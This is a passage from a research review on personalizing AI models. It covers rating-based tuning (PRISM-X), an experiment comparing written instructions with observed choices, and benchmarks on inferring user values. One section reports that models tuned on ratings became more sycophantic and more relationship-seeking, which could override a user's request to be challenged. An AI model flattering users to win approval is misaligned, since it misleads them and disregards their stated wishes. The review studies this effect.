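Here p is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the original model. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. This is the DPO method that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for their adapters, except that the probability now depends on the user.

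With only a few dozen ratings from each person, learning every vector from scratch would be difficult. The method therefore builds each vector from components that all users share:

vector for user u = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

Training fits the components V to all users' ratings and each user's weights w to that user's own ratings. Suppose one component makes answers brief and another makes them warm. If Dana tends to prefer brief answers, her ratings will raise her weight on the first. Real components have no such labels, and their effects are hard to interpret. Training also fits a generic vector, which captures what users have in common and is used for people who have not rated anything.

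### A small gain from personal ratings

Each participant first chose the best of four opening answers, then continued all four conversations and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | First choice | Rating compared with base | Average length of first answer | Rating compared with base, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | 355 characters | +3.26 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | 355 characters | +2.54 |
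| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 306 characters | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | 262 characters | −1.96 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model, and most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like. The personalized model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, about a quarter of its total gain over the base model. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the personalized model beat the pooled one in only 51% of comparisons.

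One explanation is that people largely agree about what makes a good answer. Another is that each person supplied too few ratings, which fits Chen and colleagues' difficulty in estimating individual tastes. Kirk and colleagues add that the pooled model may have adapted to individuals indirectly, through the subjects they asked about. It could learn that people who ask about recipes like one style and people who ask about religion like another, and participants may have returned to the same subjects. More ratings per person could separate these explanations.

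Participants were poor judges of which model had been personalized. The odds that they would pick the opening answer from the pooled model, which had no information about them, as the most personalized were 1.51 times those for the base model. The odds for the prompted model, which did have information about them, were only 0.80 times those for the base model. In 79.4% of trials, participants also liked the answer that felt most personalized best. Asking users whether an assistant feels personal may therefore mostly reveal whether they like it.

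### Why this was not a contest between stated and inferred values

The personalized and prompted models differed in both data source and method, so their results cannot show whether ratings are a better guide than people's own words. Also, no prompt contained only what the participant had written. For half the participants, the prompt contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. For the other half, GPT-4o wrote a summary that combined those facts and the participant's stated wishes with their 2023 conversations and ratings. The ratings were deliberate judgements, so neither model relied only on values inferred from ordinary use.

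The personalized model beat the prompted one by 9.40 points, but the pooled model beat the prompted one by 7.94 points without any information about the individual user. General tuning can therefore account for most of the personalized model's lead. A fair comparison would use one tuned model and give it either a person's written instruction or the vector learned from their ratings.

The models' answers also differed in length, and the prompted model wrote the shortest. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being the first choice by 1.57. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found that the prompted model's odds of being the first choice were almost the same as the base model's (0.98 times, compared with 0.80 before), although its ratings remained lower. The adjustment also reduced the gap in ratings between personalized and pooled tuning to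 about 0.7 points. It may overcorrect, because a model that has learned to write longer answers for a user who likes them serves her well.

The prompts were probably weak. Adding the summary to the demographic facts made no reliable difference to the ratings, so the models may have made little use of people's stated wishes. The result also depended heavily on the set-up, since the larger of the two Llama models used for prompting scored 6 points lower than the smaller one. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with more capable models. PRISM-X does not establish that choices work better than prompts, though an economic experiment with a more direct comparison found that they can.

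PRISM-X also gives a rough idea of how well a description of a person predicts which model she prefers. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, written wishes and description of her values, then had it read her four conversations and predict how she would rank the models. It identified her favourite 40.1% of the time. Always naming the personalized model would have been right about a third of the time, so the descriptions may have helped a little. GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever conversation came first, which probably lowered its score. It did not rank the same conversations without the descriptions, so it is unknown how much people's own words contributed.

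### Flattery and ratings

A model trained on ratings learns whatever raises them, including behavior people would not ask for. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the untuned ones on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher on seeking a relationship with the user (for example, by claiming shared experiences), and 0.46 higher on giving specific, tailored content. They were slightly less willing to take a position.

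All three traits that increased were associated with higher ratings, even among answers of similar length. Each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for seeking a relationship. If these associations are causal, the extra specificity raised the tuned models' ratings by about 2.2 points and the extra sycophancy by about 1.1. More specific answers are probably a real improvement, so the tuned models did not succeed through flattery alone.

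Sycophancy is a particular risk for someone like Dana, who asked the assistant to challenge her assumptions. If she rates agreeable answers higher in the moment, training on her ratings will teach the model to disregard her instruction. PRISM-X did not test whether people who asked for frankness were as susceptible to flattery as others. Pooled tuning carries this risk too, because it uses the same kind of ratings. But in a personalized system, a user's own momentary reactions could be stored in a vector she cannot read and gradually override what she wrote.

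### Two years between statements

Between the 2023 and 2025 studies, the share of returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Their written wishes changed much less, and 92.0% still endorsed their 2023 instructions.

The 46.8% who edited the text changed an average of 121 characters. Some corrected only spelling or grammar. Others turned an absolute rule into one with exceptions, or wrote separate rules for research and creative writing. So a person can endorse an old instruction and still want to refine it. An assistant that shows Dana her instruction once a year could pick up changes she would not have thought to report.

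Kirk and colleagues also sorted the wishes into 20 groups by subject. Only the wish for guidance tailored to the individual became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. The other groups would have looked stable anyway, because more than half of the participants left the old text unchanged.

The study did not measure the stability of ratings in the same way. The vectors learned in 2023 still gave a small advantage in 2025, which suggests that some of the tastes behind the ratings had lasted. But nobody tested the vectors in 2023, so we can't tell how much of their advantage had faded. Stable wishes can also be a poor guide to ratings. Dana might want "informative" answers for years, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this would reveal little about what length of answer she prefers.

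### Judgements and behavioural signals

Behavioural signals and explicit judgements had low agreement in PRISM-X, about 30–39%. Expecting 100% would be unfair, because explicit judgements do not fully agree with each other. Participants' ratings and rankings, given within minutes of each other, put the same model at the top 68.8% of the time.

The behavioural differences were also tiny. People wrote about 13 more characters to the personalized model than to the base model, in conversations where they typically wrote around 200. The experiment may have suppressed larger differences, because Kirk and colleagues had told participants to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion. Participants who followed that instruction would write even to models they disliked, which they could stop using in ordinary life. Signals such as returning the next day or acting on advice might agree better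 with what people say, but PRISM-X could not observe them.

### Which methods people find acceptable

At the end of PRISM-X, participants rated six ways of personalizing an AI from 0 to 100 on whether each would be useful, leave them in control and feel comfortable. Kirk and colleagues averaged the three ratings into an acceptability score. Methods that rely on deliberate input scored 74.2, compared with 52.5 for methods that work without it.

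| Source of information | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Active | 76 |
| Ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographics | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, by camera | Passive | 36 |

The passive average is low partly because of the camera. The other three passive methods average 58. Chat history, the source that behavioural inference most often uses, scored slightly lower than ratings. People expected it to be nearly as useful as written instructions, scoring it only about 6 points lower, but they scored it about 15 points lower for control and 14 for comfort. Letting users see and correct what an assistant has inferred from their chats might narrow those gaps, though the survey did not cover this.

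It also did not cover values questionnaires. A questionnaire requires deliberate answers, like the methods people liked most, but it collects psychological information, which many were reluctant to share. The respondents were the 35% of the original participants who returned for a second study of AI, and they had just spent most of an hour rating answers, so they may be more comfortable with such methods than the public. The scores show that people can object to a source of information even when they expect it to work, but how much weight designers should give these attitudes is an ethical question that the scores can't answer.

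## Written instructions compared with observed choices in an economic experiment

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's words with their choices directly, which PRISM-X did not. They kept the model the same and varied only the information it received about a person, which was either an instruction she had written or a list of choices she had made. The choices were between gambles for small sums of money, which are very different from broad values, but the comparison is much cleaner than PRISM-X's.

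### What choices are supposed to reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. Suppose she has $40 for lunches and buys 10 coffees at $2 and 5 sandwiches at $4. Coffee then rises to $4, sandwiches fall to $3, and her budget rises to $46. She now buys 7 coffees and 6 sandwiches. This basket would have cost $38 at the old prices, so she could have afforded it then but chose the first one. The first basket now costs $55, which she can't afford. An economist can therefore infer from her choices alone that she is worse off, even though she has $6 more to spend.

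The reasoning only works if her preferences have stayed the same and her choices reflect what she wants, rather than a mistake, a habit or the way a shop displays its goods. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists traditionally assumed that people can rank every pair of outcomes, that their rankings are consistent, and that irrelevant features of the situation do not affect them. Behavioural research has found systematic exceptions. In studies by Slovic and Lichtenstein, described in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

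An observer can also misread a sensible person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last fruit in the bowl, but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices break the standard rules of consistency, but only because she thinks it rude to take the last fruit.

The encyclopedia also describes a dispute over what a preference is. Some economists treat it as a summary of a pattern in someone's choices, while others treat it as a state of mind that, together with beliefs, produces choices. An AI agent that predicts what Dana will choose has learned her preferences under the first view, but under the second it may have learned her mistakes too.

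### Thirteen gambles and an instruction

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online and had them choose one gamble from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy because one gamble was clearly better. Five were hard, with similar average payments or several possible outcomes, and six tested for known inconsistencies. The screen showed summary figures for each gamble, such as its average and highest payments.

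Subjects then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose between similar gambles on their behalf. They could see their 13 earlier choices and had to spend at least a minute writing. Ellis and Huang gave them no sample instructions, to avoid influencing what they wrote. Finally, the subjects chose between gambles in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents.

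For each subject, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the instruction and another received the list of earlier choices. Each copy predicted the 13 new choices, and the match rate is the share it got right. Subjects had a reason to write carefully because, on top of a $5 fee, they received the outcome of one randomly drawn gamble, which either they or an agent had chosen.

The spring 2026 version of the paper covers 147 subjects:

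| What the prediction used | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| The subject's own instruction | 71% |
| Her instruction and her choices | 72% |
| A description that Claude wrote from her choices | 74% |
| Her choices | 75% |
| A standard economic formula fitted to her choices | 76% |

Predictions based on observed choices were four percentage points more accurate than predictions based on written instructions, or about one extra correct prediction for every two people. The formula did about as well as Claude. It describes each person with two numbers, one for how much she dislikes risk and one for how consistently she chooses.

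In a September revision with 267 subjects, the match rates were 74% for agents given a subject's choices and 71% for agents given written instructions. An agent with no information about the subject was right 65% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what people in general tend to choose. The 13 choices added nine points to that baseline, and the instruction added six. As few as two choices predicted as well as a written instruction. This is a modest result, because six points amount to less than one extra correct prediction in 13.

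### Why the instructions fell short

Anyone who writes an instruction has to foresee the cases it will apply to. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Instructions about the gambles could fail in a similar way. In one easy pair, the first gamble paid $15.00 or $11.50 with equal chances, while the second paid $15.50 a quarter of the time and $2.50 otherwise. An agent told to "go for the biggest prize" might take the second gamble because its top prize was 50 cents higher. Observed choices had a clear advantage over instructions on the easy pairs and on those that tested for inconsistency, but on the hard pairs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

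Two checks suggest that the main problem was how subjects wrote their instructions, rather than how the agent interpreted them. Ellis and Huang used each subject's instruction to predict the 13 choices she had already made. The predictions matched only 69% of those choices, even though they had been on her screen while she wrote. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write a description of each subject's preferences, using the same choices and the same guidance that the subject had received. An agent that read this description did almost as well as one that saw the choices. A short text can therefore contain most of the useful information, but people found it hard to write one.

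The result depends somewhat on the model. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its descriptions were no more useful than the subjects' own instructions, but it made better predictions when given Claude's descriptions.

An assistant could use this approach to draft a description of a user's preferences from her past decisions and ask her to correct it. She could read the draft, unlike the vectors in PRISM-X. But her corrections might make predictions based on it worse if she replaced an accurate description of her habits with a more flattering one.

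### The Allais pattern

The gap between the two sources was largest among people whose choices broke a basic rule of economic theory. Two of the pairs show how this can happen:

| Pair | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4, otherwise nothing |
| Second | 25% chance of $3, otherwise nothing | 20% chance of $4, otherwise nothing |

Some people choose the certain $3 in the first pair but the chance of $4 in the second. These choices are inconsistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For a typical subject in this experiment, the utility of a sum was roughly the number of dollars raised to the power of 0.65, which gives 2.04 for $3 and 2.46 for $4. In the first pair, the certain $3 therefore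 has a slightly higher value than the 80% chance of $4 (2.04 versus 0.8 × 2.46 = 1.97). The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, so the values become 0.51 and 0.49, and the $3 option is still higher. The same option would be higher in both pairs whatever the utilities were, because dividing two numbers by four never changes which is larger.

The economist Maurice Allais described violations of this kind in 1953. One explanation is that people value certainty in itself, and only the first pair includes a certain option.

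Each subject could show up to four such switches, in either direction, and 76% showed at least one. Each additional switch lowered the match rate by 4.4 points for agents that used instructions and by 2.2 points for agents that used choices. Instructions and choices worked about equally well for subjects who never switched, but by the same estimates, four switches would produce a gap of almost 10 points.

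A consistent attitude to risk is easy to write down, for example as "take the higher average unless the risk is large". Somebody who switches would have to describe an exception that she may not know she makes, although her choices already include it. Carelessness could also explain part of the gap. A person who tossed a coin for every question would show at least one switch 94% of the time, so inattentive subjects probably switched more, and they may also have written poor instructions. Ellis and Huang adjusted for scores on a short reasoning test, which is only a rough substitute for measuring effort.

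### Letting people pick the method

Before the second round, subjects could give an agent either their instruction or their choices, and 59% gave it their choices. In the spring version, 35% of all subjects picked the source that turned out to predict them less well. In the September revision, 56% of the subjects for whom the two sources differed picked the better predictor, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

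Bad luck explains part of this, since with only 13 predictions per agent, a subject can pick the better method and still see it lose by one question. But luck doesn't explain why people who relied on their written instructions expected the instructions to win by 7.3 points on average, when their observed choices won by 4.1.

Users who are offered a choice of method may therefore not get the more accurate one. A developer could help by showing users how both methods would have handled their past decisions. Accuracy may also matter less to people outside an experiment. Only 12% of the subjects gave a reason for their decision other than getting good results, which is natural when the stakes are a few dollars. PRISM-X participants rated written instructions well above chat history for control. Dana might accept slightly worse predictions in return for a text she can read and change.

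Giving the agent both sources did not solve the problem either. The instruction and the choices led to different predictions in a quarter of cases, and Claude followed the instruction in 66% of those. The four-point gap in match rates implies that the choices gave the correct prediction in roughly 58% of these conflicts, so Claude tended to follow the less accurate source. GPT-5.4 followed the choices 48% of the time and did about as well with both sources as with choices alone. Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude's training may make it follow more strictly what people say they want. Two assistants with the same information about Dana could then resolve a conflict differently, even if neither developer had set a rule for it.

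### How far the result carries

Ellis and Huang define success as predicting what the subject would choose, which favours an agent that was given her earlier choices. That agent's 13 examples had the same format as the test, came from the same half-hour and contained the same habits and errors. If a subject switches between the two pairs in the table because certainty distracts her, an agent that predicts the switch gets credit for it. She might have preferred an agent that chose consistently on her behalf, and a written instruction is the obvious way to ask for that. A fairer test of what people want would show them where the two agents differed, explain the consequences and ask which decision they endorsed.

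The match rate also counts every wrong prediction equally. Some pairs had identical average payments, so a wrong prediction there may have cost the subject little, but one in an easy pair could cost her several dollars.

The experiment deliberately left out two common reasons why people's choices conflict with their words. Ellis and Huang note that choosing between gambles involves neither the temptation to put off something unpleasant nor the wish to look good. Both matter in ordinary life, where a person may state an admirable goal and then act against it.

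Most of what made choices so informative in this experiment is missing when someone asks for advice on a promotion. Dana will not face 13 similar promotions, and when she asks for help with a pay negotiation, she is not choosing between her job and her parents. Nobody can score the advice against a correct answer either, since her taking the job would not show that she was right to take it. In PRISM, where the evidence was messier, Chen and colleagues found that neither stated priorities nor past ratings helped much in predicting which answer a person would prefer.

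### When economists distrust choices

Economists have long studied choices that may not serve the person who makes them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. Their example is retirement plans at four American companies. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. If both figures revealed what employees wanted, changing the default would have reversed the preferences of about half the workforce.

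The paper's five warning signs are accepting a default, complexity, lack of experience, marketing and consequences that arrive much later. Dana's decision about the promotion has at least three of them, because it is complex, unfamiliar and long-term.

Delayed consequences can lead one person to reveal opposite preferences at different times. Suppose she gives full weight to whatever happens today and half weight to everything later. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit the next day. When she plans it a week ahead, both amounts count half, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and she schedules it. When the day comes, the effort counts in full, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and she puts it off. A system that learned from her calendar and one that learned from her completed tasks would infer opposite preferences.

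Beshears and colleagues recommend that economists give more weight to choices that people make actively and with experience, rather than ignore choices altogether. When one company made new employees decide, with no default, enrolment was between the rates under the two default systems, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. Experience matters because people learn from mistakes. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and probably few of them want to pay late fees.

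Beshears and colleagues also argue that what people say should have "some standing" but should not be taken at face value. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they saved too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. What these employees said is a poor prediction of what they will do, but it is a reason to doubt that their savings rate is the one they want. Beshears and colleagues would let governments offer advice only when several measures of people's interests agree and people remain free to ignore it.

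Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, studied trade-offs closer to Dana's. They note that people may say relationships matter more than income and still choose a better-paid job over a more fulfilling one, but they do not treat that choice as proof of what people really want. For example, economists have estimated the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but the people who take such jobs may have unusual preferences, and most people are bad at judging small risks of death.

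The researchers had Americans read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships, income and age at death, and the main analysis includes 2,907 people. Choosing between concrete lives avoids both abstract ratings and the temptations of the moment, but the choice is still hypothetical.

Even these considered choices were noisy. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they picked the same life 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random in 30% of cases. If so, a model that perfectly predicted everyone's real preferences would still match only about 85% of their answers, because half of the random answers would differ from its predictions. One past decision is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants, even when they have thought about it.

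GPT-5.4's prediction matched a person's choice 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. The choice of another person who read the same two stories matched 61% of the time. The model's advantage came partly from answering more consistently than people do. Abdel Haq and colleagues then gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with their answers to eight questions about subjects such as work, money, risk and altruism, but its predictions hardly improved. Those eight questions were much cruder than the PVQ, and the model had none of the person's earlier choices to learn from. Still, the result resembles the 65% baseline in the gambling experiment, since in both cases most of the model's accuracy came from predicting what people in general prefer. An assistant could be right about Dana fairly often this way while having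 learned almost nothing about her in particular.

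## Whether models infer a value or a surface habit

An assistant can also predict a user's choices correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a user always picks the kinder of two answers, and the kinder answer is always worded informally. This creates an identification problem, because a taste for kindness and a taste for informality fit her choices equally well, and the assistant cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

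Suppose an answer's appeal to her is a × kindness + b × informality. Every past choice was between an answer with both qualities and an answer with neither, so it depended only on a + b. The weights (a, b) = (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) therefore fit the record equally well. Their predictions differ when she has to choose between a kind but formal answer and an unkind but informal one, because that choice depends on a − b, which is 2, −2 and 0 respectively. More choices of the old type would give no information about a − b.

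People solve such problems with background knowledge. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would assume that she chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet. The standard statistical model for learning from choices doesn't include this background knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. A language model might do better because its training data includes a great deal of text about why people choose things.

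### The Deep Value Benchmark

Researchers can test which explanation a model adopts by giving it ambiguous examples and then a case where the explanations lead to different answers. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with two GPT-3 models in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one test, the models saw positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, then had to label reviews that broke this pattern, such as positive restaurant reviews. They mostly went by sentiment rather than subject. On tasks that compared two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, while a version trained with human feedback relied on meaning. Language models are therefore not always biased towards surface features.

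*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to users' values. It used six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and not harming others, and five of Schwartz's values: security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. It rewrote each as a principle for an AI agent, so tradition became respect for traditional culture and religion. The benchmark therefore concerns how users want an agent to behave, which is narrower than what they value in life. The surface features were 20 pairs of opposites, such as regular or minimal feedback.

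A language model used combinations of values and features to generate fictional users' choices between two AI agents, in areas such as law, finance and healthcare. For each of 400 combinations, the tested models read 5, 20 or 40 past choices and then predicted the user's choice in ten new cases, each in a separate prompt.

The main measure is the deep value generalization rate:

rate = test choices that follow the value / all test choices

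A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and one that guessed would score about 0.5.

One published item concerns a user who is choosing AI agents for legal work. In four examples, the user prefers an agent that avoids harm and gives regular updates to one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The test swaps the updates:

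| Stage | Harm-avoiding agent | Error-correcting agent | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Regular updates | Few updates | Harm-avoiding agent, four times out of four |
| Test | Few updates | Regular updates | The model has to predict it |

The model has followed the value if it predicts that the user will pick the harm-avoiding agent, and the liking for updates if it predicts the other agent.

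The frequency of updates is easier to see than the concern about harm, because the examples describe the frequency outright, while a reader has to recognise the concern in phrases about avoiding pitfalls and legal risks. The values also overlap, since correcting an error can prevent harm. In one example, regular updates are themselves a way to prevent problems, so a user who cares about harm might want them for that reason.

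### Results by model and value

The average rate across nine models was 0.30, and every model scored below chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried two other prompts on a smaller set of items. One told the models to follow the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences if the two conflicted, and the other asked for a 50-word rationale before the answer.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow values | Rationale first |
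|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The explicit instruction raised the average only to 0.33. Asking for a rationale lowered it to 0.25, and the rationales often mentioned the surface features. Larger models did no better overall. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model had the higher rate.

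The number of examples made almost no difference, with rates of 0.31 for the shortest lists and 0.30 for the two longer ones. This is expected from the design, because every example pairs the value with the same feature, so adding more doesn't help to separate the two. A longer chat history has the same weakness if the user always asks for help with the same kind of task.

Differences between values were larger. The rate was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism. Honesty and self-improvement had the lowest rates. Even for tradition, the models followed the value only about as often as if they had chosen by coin toss. Rates tended to be higher for values the models rated as distinctive and uncommon. Tradition may have done well because a mention of religion or custom stands out in a description of an AI agent, but this analysis was exploratory and can't establish a cause.

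### Whether people and models can see the values

Low scores would mean little if readers couldn't detect the values in the text, so Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three checks with people. In the first, 28 raters were given definitions of deep values and shallow preferences, then placed pairs on a scale from −2 (deep) to 2 (shallow). The values averaged −0.98 and the candidate surface features 0.34. For the 20 features in the benchmark, raters who gave a non-neutral rating classified the pairs correctly 91% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same ratings to select the features.

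In another check, 20 people learned which of two values a user preferred and predicted which agent the user would choose. They picked the agent that embodied that value in 91% of 200 trials. In the remaining check, 21 people learned which value and surface feature each agent combined, and matched these descriptions to the agents with 98% accuracy. They could have done this using the surface feature alone, so the 91% result is better evidence that people can recognise the values.

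The language models did just as well when given this information. They chose the matching agent 95% of the time when told which value the user preferred, and they matched descriptions to agents with 99% accuracy. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty is in inferring the value behind a record of choices. But the prediction task also left out the past choices that pointed towards the opposite answer in the main test. A model might recognise the value in the main test and still give more weight to the repeated surface features. An experiment that named the value and kept the examples would separate these explanations.

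### Is following the surface feature a mistake?

When the examples fit both explanations equally well, they give no reason to favour the value over the surface habit. The best prediction then depends on what usually drives such choices. Suppose 70% of users with the legal record above care mainly about updates. To be right most often, a model should predict the agent with regular updates for all of these users. It would be right for 70% of them but score 0 on the benchmark. A rate below 0.5 therefore shows a bias towards surface features, but not that the predictions are wrong.

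Ashkinaze and colleagues accept much of this objection. They agree that predicting the value is not always reasonable, since values are harder to see and do not always guide choices. They describe the perfect pairing as a deliberate worst case and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates. Their main reply is that the models stayed below chance even when explicitly told to defer to values, which made the objective unambiguous.

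This reply is a good answer to the argument about what usually drives choices, because a model told to follow values should ignore how common it is to care about updates. But the instruction was still somewhat ambiguous, because it did not define a shallow preference or name the value, and a wish for regular updates could look like a value, such as openness. The human raters had definitions and examples. No humans took the main test, so it is unclear whether they would score above 0.30.

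An assistant can respond to ambiguity more usefully by getting better evidence. Suppose Dana keeps choosing drafts that question her plans, and those drafts are also the shortest. Her assistant could offer her a long draft that questions her plan and a short one that agrees with it. Her choice between them would be better evidence of which quality she prefers than another month of choices in which the shortest draft is also the one that questions her plan.

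### Later tests of the same question

The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and there appears to be no published rerun on 2026 models. The 0.30 average therefore describes an older generation. Current models can write much more than 50 words of reasoning before they answer, so the poor results with short rationales may not apply to them.

In related experiments on real choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films, with 20 choices each. A language model had proposed ten meaningful dimensions for each task, such as privacy for the dilemmas and suspense for the films. A preference model limited to these dimensions was 8.1 percentage points more accurate on new dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on new films than one limited to ten random dimensions. But random dimensions are easy to beat, and for films, ten dimensions chosen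 only to capture as much variation as possible did about as well as the meaningful ones.

Some participants could also correct the model's inferences after each choice. Keeping or removing an inference improved accuracy by 4.5 points on dilemmas but made no reliable difference on films. Adjusting an inference's strength improved accuracy by 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. Corrections helped most early on, when the model had few choices to learn from. Participants preferred the corrected film profiles even in the keep-or-remove group, where corrections had not reliably improved accuracy. A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it predicts her choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also collects explicit criteria alongside people's rankings of answers, so that developers can inspect why people preferred an answer.

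The same problem arises in shopping records, a less artificial setting. In *Behavior2Value*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 5,440 purchases on the Chinese platform Taobao, each preceded by an average of 341 searches, clicks and other actions. They point out that an expensive purchase does not prove that a shopper is indifferent to price, and that reading reviews does not prove that a shopper fears risk. They trained a small model to judge, for each of 28 consumer values, whether the evidence supported it, did not support it or was insufficient. The model identified the main value in 65.2% of test cases, compared with 60.3% for a version trained without the "insufficient" verdict.

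The verdict resembles the "no data" option that Koo and colleagues used for chat histories. But psychology experts supplied the correct answers for the shopping test without anyone asking the shoppers, so the 65.2% measures agreement with the experts' interpretations. The experts could have made the same mistakes as the model.

Inferring deeper motives may reduce accuracy. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that connects observations of a user across days and applications. For example, a user who juggles administrative tasks may tend to overcommit, or may be putting off something more important, depending on what else she is doing. The system's conclusions were rated deeper than those of an existing method (an average of 1.17 versus −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3) but less accurate (1.30 versus 1.72). The study did not vary motives and surface habits independently,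 so it can't show which one the system detected.

### Models trained on a user's data

The Deep Value Benchmark put all its examples in the prompt and did not fine-tune the models. Its results may reflect biases from the models' earlier training, but they do not show what a model would learn from fine-tuning on one person's history. A large history could help if it included choices where the value and the habit favored different options. Without such choices, the same ambiguity would remain.

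Trained models may also pick up surface habits, such as the length and flattery that raised ratings in PRISM. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) contains a proof that DPO can amplify accidental correlations. If a feature of the setting appears more often with the preferred items, the model relies on it more and more as training continues. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) describes a similar error in fine-tuned recommendation models. Someone who had watched several films from a narrow range of years might get recommendations only from those years.

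Training a model on the right value can still have unexpected effects on how it applies other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The similarity between a model's internal activations when it applied the two values predicted this better (0.45). Liu and colleagues used public and synthetic data about values in general, so the size of these effects in a model trained for one user is unknown.

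A model trained on many users' choices may also fail to learn anything specific about each of them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a learned component can predict choices well without corresponding to a stable value. It recommends checking whether the component reappears in different data samples, applies to new questions and adds anything to simpler information about the person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a failure on the first check. The method learned a general direction of preference that was stable across repeated training runs, but its adjustments for individual users carried no reproducible signal. It did recover individual differences planted in artificial data. The paper attributes the failure to the limits of the model and the available data, and does not conclude that users lack individual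 preferences.

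## How assistants handle preferences that change

An assistant can infer a preference correctly and still be wrong about it a few months later because the user has changed. Dana wrote "challenge my assumptions" when she was settled in her job. If she takes the promotion, she may spend her days defending decisions and prefer some encouragement in the evening. She will probably mention the new job many times without thinking of the old instruction. The assistant would have to notice that her circumstances have changed, judge whether the instruction still fits and, if not, work out what she would like instead.

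Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed people for *HorizonBench* to find out how often preferences shift around such events, then used simulated users to test whether models detect these shifts. They released the benchmark in April 2026 and revised it in November.

### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

The survey followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. These ranged from concrete matters such as spicy food, crowds and hard exercise to attitudes toward risk, planning and recognition. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next round, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

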